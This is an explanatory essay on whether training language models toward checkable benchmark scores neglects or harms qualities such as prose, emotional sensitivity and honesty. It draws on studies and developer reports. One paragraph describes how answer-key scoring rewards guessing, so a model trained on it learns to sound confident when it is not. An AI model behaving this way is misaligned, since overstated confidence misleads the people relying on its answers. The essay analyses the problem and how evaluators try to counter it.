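Many critics go beyond calling scores poor predictors and claim that other qualities fall behind or get worse when developers train towards checkable scores. Falling behind and getting worse have different causes.

A quality can fall behind because nobody works on it. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest coding score. If prose quality is unrelated to coding ability, the released version's prose will on average be no better or worse than that of the other nine. After several rounds, coding will have improved a lot and prose hardly at all.

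A model's prose gets worse only if whatever raises its coding score also damages its writing. Exams with an answer key can damage honesty in this way. If a correct answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Training on those marks will teach the model to sound sure when it isn't. An evaluator can reduce this problem by also scoring the quality the exam leaves out. Artificial Analysis, for example, now bases 5% of its index on how well a model avoids making up answers.

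Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who wants to use AI to support patients, argues in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that qualities without benchmarks get neglected. Language models repeatedly gave patients upsetting or inappropriate messages. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, was more emotionally sensitive, but a journalist suggested to him that this mattered less because standard benchmarks couldn't assess it. Reiter had also tried and failed to get support for building benchmarks that could. He says that a quality without a benchmark seems unimportant, so nobody wants to pay for one, and the quality remains unmeasured.

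He also complains that popular benchmarks test things few people need, such as difficult mathematics. That objection is a little weaker now. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which matters even if few users have such problems. His point about neglect is stronger, but GPT-4.5 is a poor example of it, because OpenAI released a model with better emotional sensitivity even though this did little to raise its scores on the standard benchmarks.

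Benchmark makers have also started to respond by measuring more than whether an answer is correct. Two benchmarks that do this, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode 2.0, now make up 30% of the Intelligence Index. The index still has no separate test of literary prose, web design or steering effort.

Few studies have measured harm directly, and most found effects that were small or ambiguous. METR estimated how fast the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores is growing, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that code quality is falling behind. Chang and colleagues trained a small model to reduce its steering error, and its side effects increased slightly. When Singh and colleagues trained models on Arena data, the gain mostly did not transfer to other tasks, but the training did no obvious damage.

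Experts viewed GPT-4o's prose more favorably after Chakrabarty's fine-tuning, so the model could evidently learn to write better than it usually did. Its ordinary training had therefore either neglected literary prose or pushed the model away from it. Checkable scores may not be the cause, because that training also included human ratings and general readers liked the original style.

None of these studies isolates the effect of training on tasks with checkable answers. A developer could test this by taking two copies of one model, giving only one of them extra training on mathematics and code, and having people compare their prose and designs without knowing which model produced which. Large developers probably have such pairs of models already, but they rarely publish these comparisons.

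Some evidence, however, suggests that skills transfer to areas nobody trained for. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. In a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Only Anthropic knows what was in the training data, but the claim, if correct, is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only at what they are trained on. Moving a robot's arm is still a task whose success can be checked, so the result is weaker evidence about prose or taste.

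Testers also told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. Its clarity therefore improved along with its scores, whereas critics would predict the opposite. Anthropic may have worked on clarity separately, in which case the improvement didn't come from transfer, but it would still show that a developer can notice and fix a weakness that the main benchmarks don't score.
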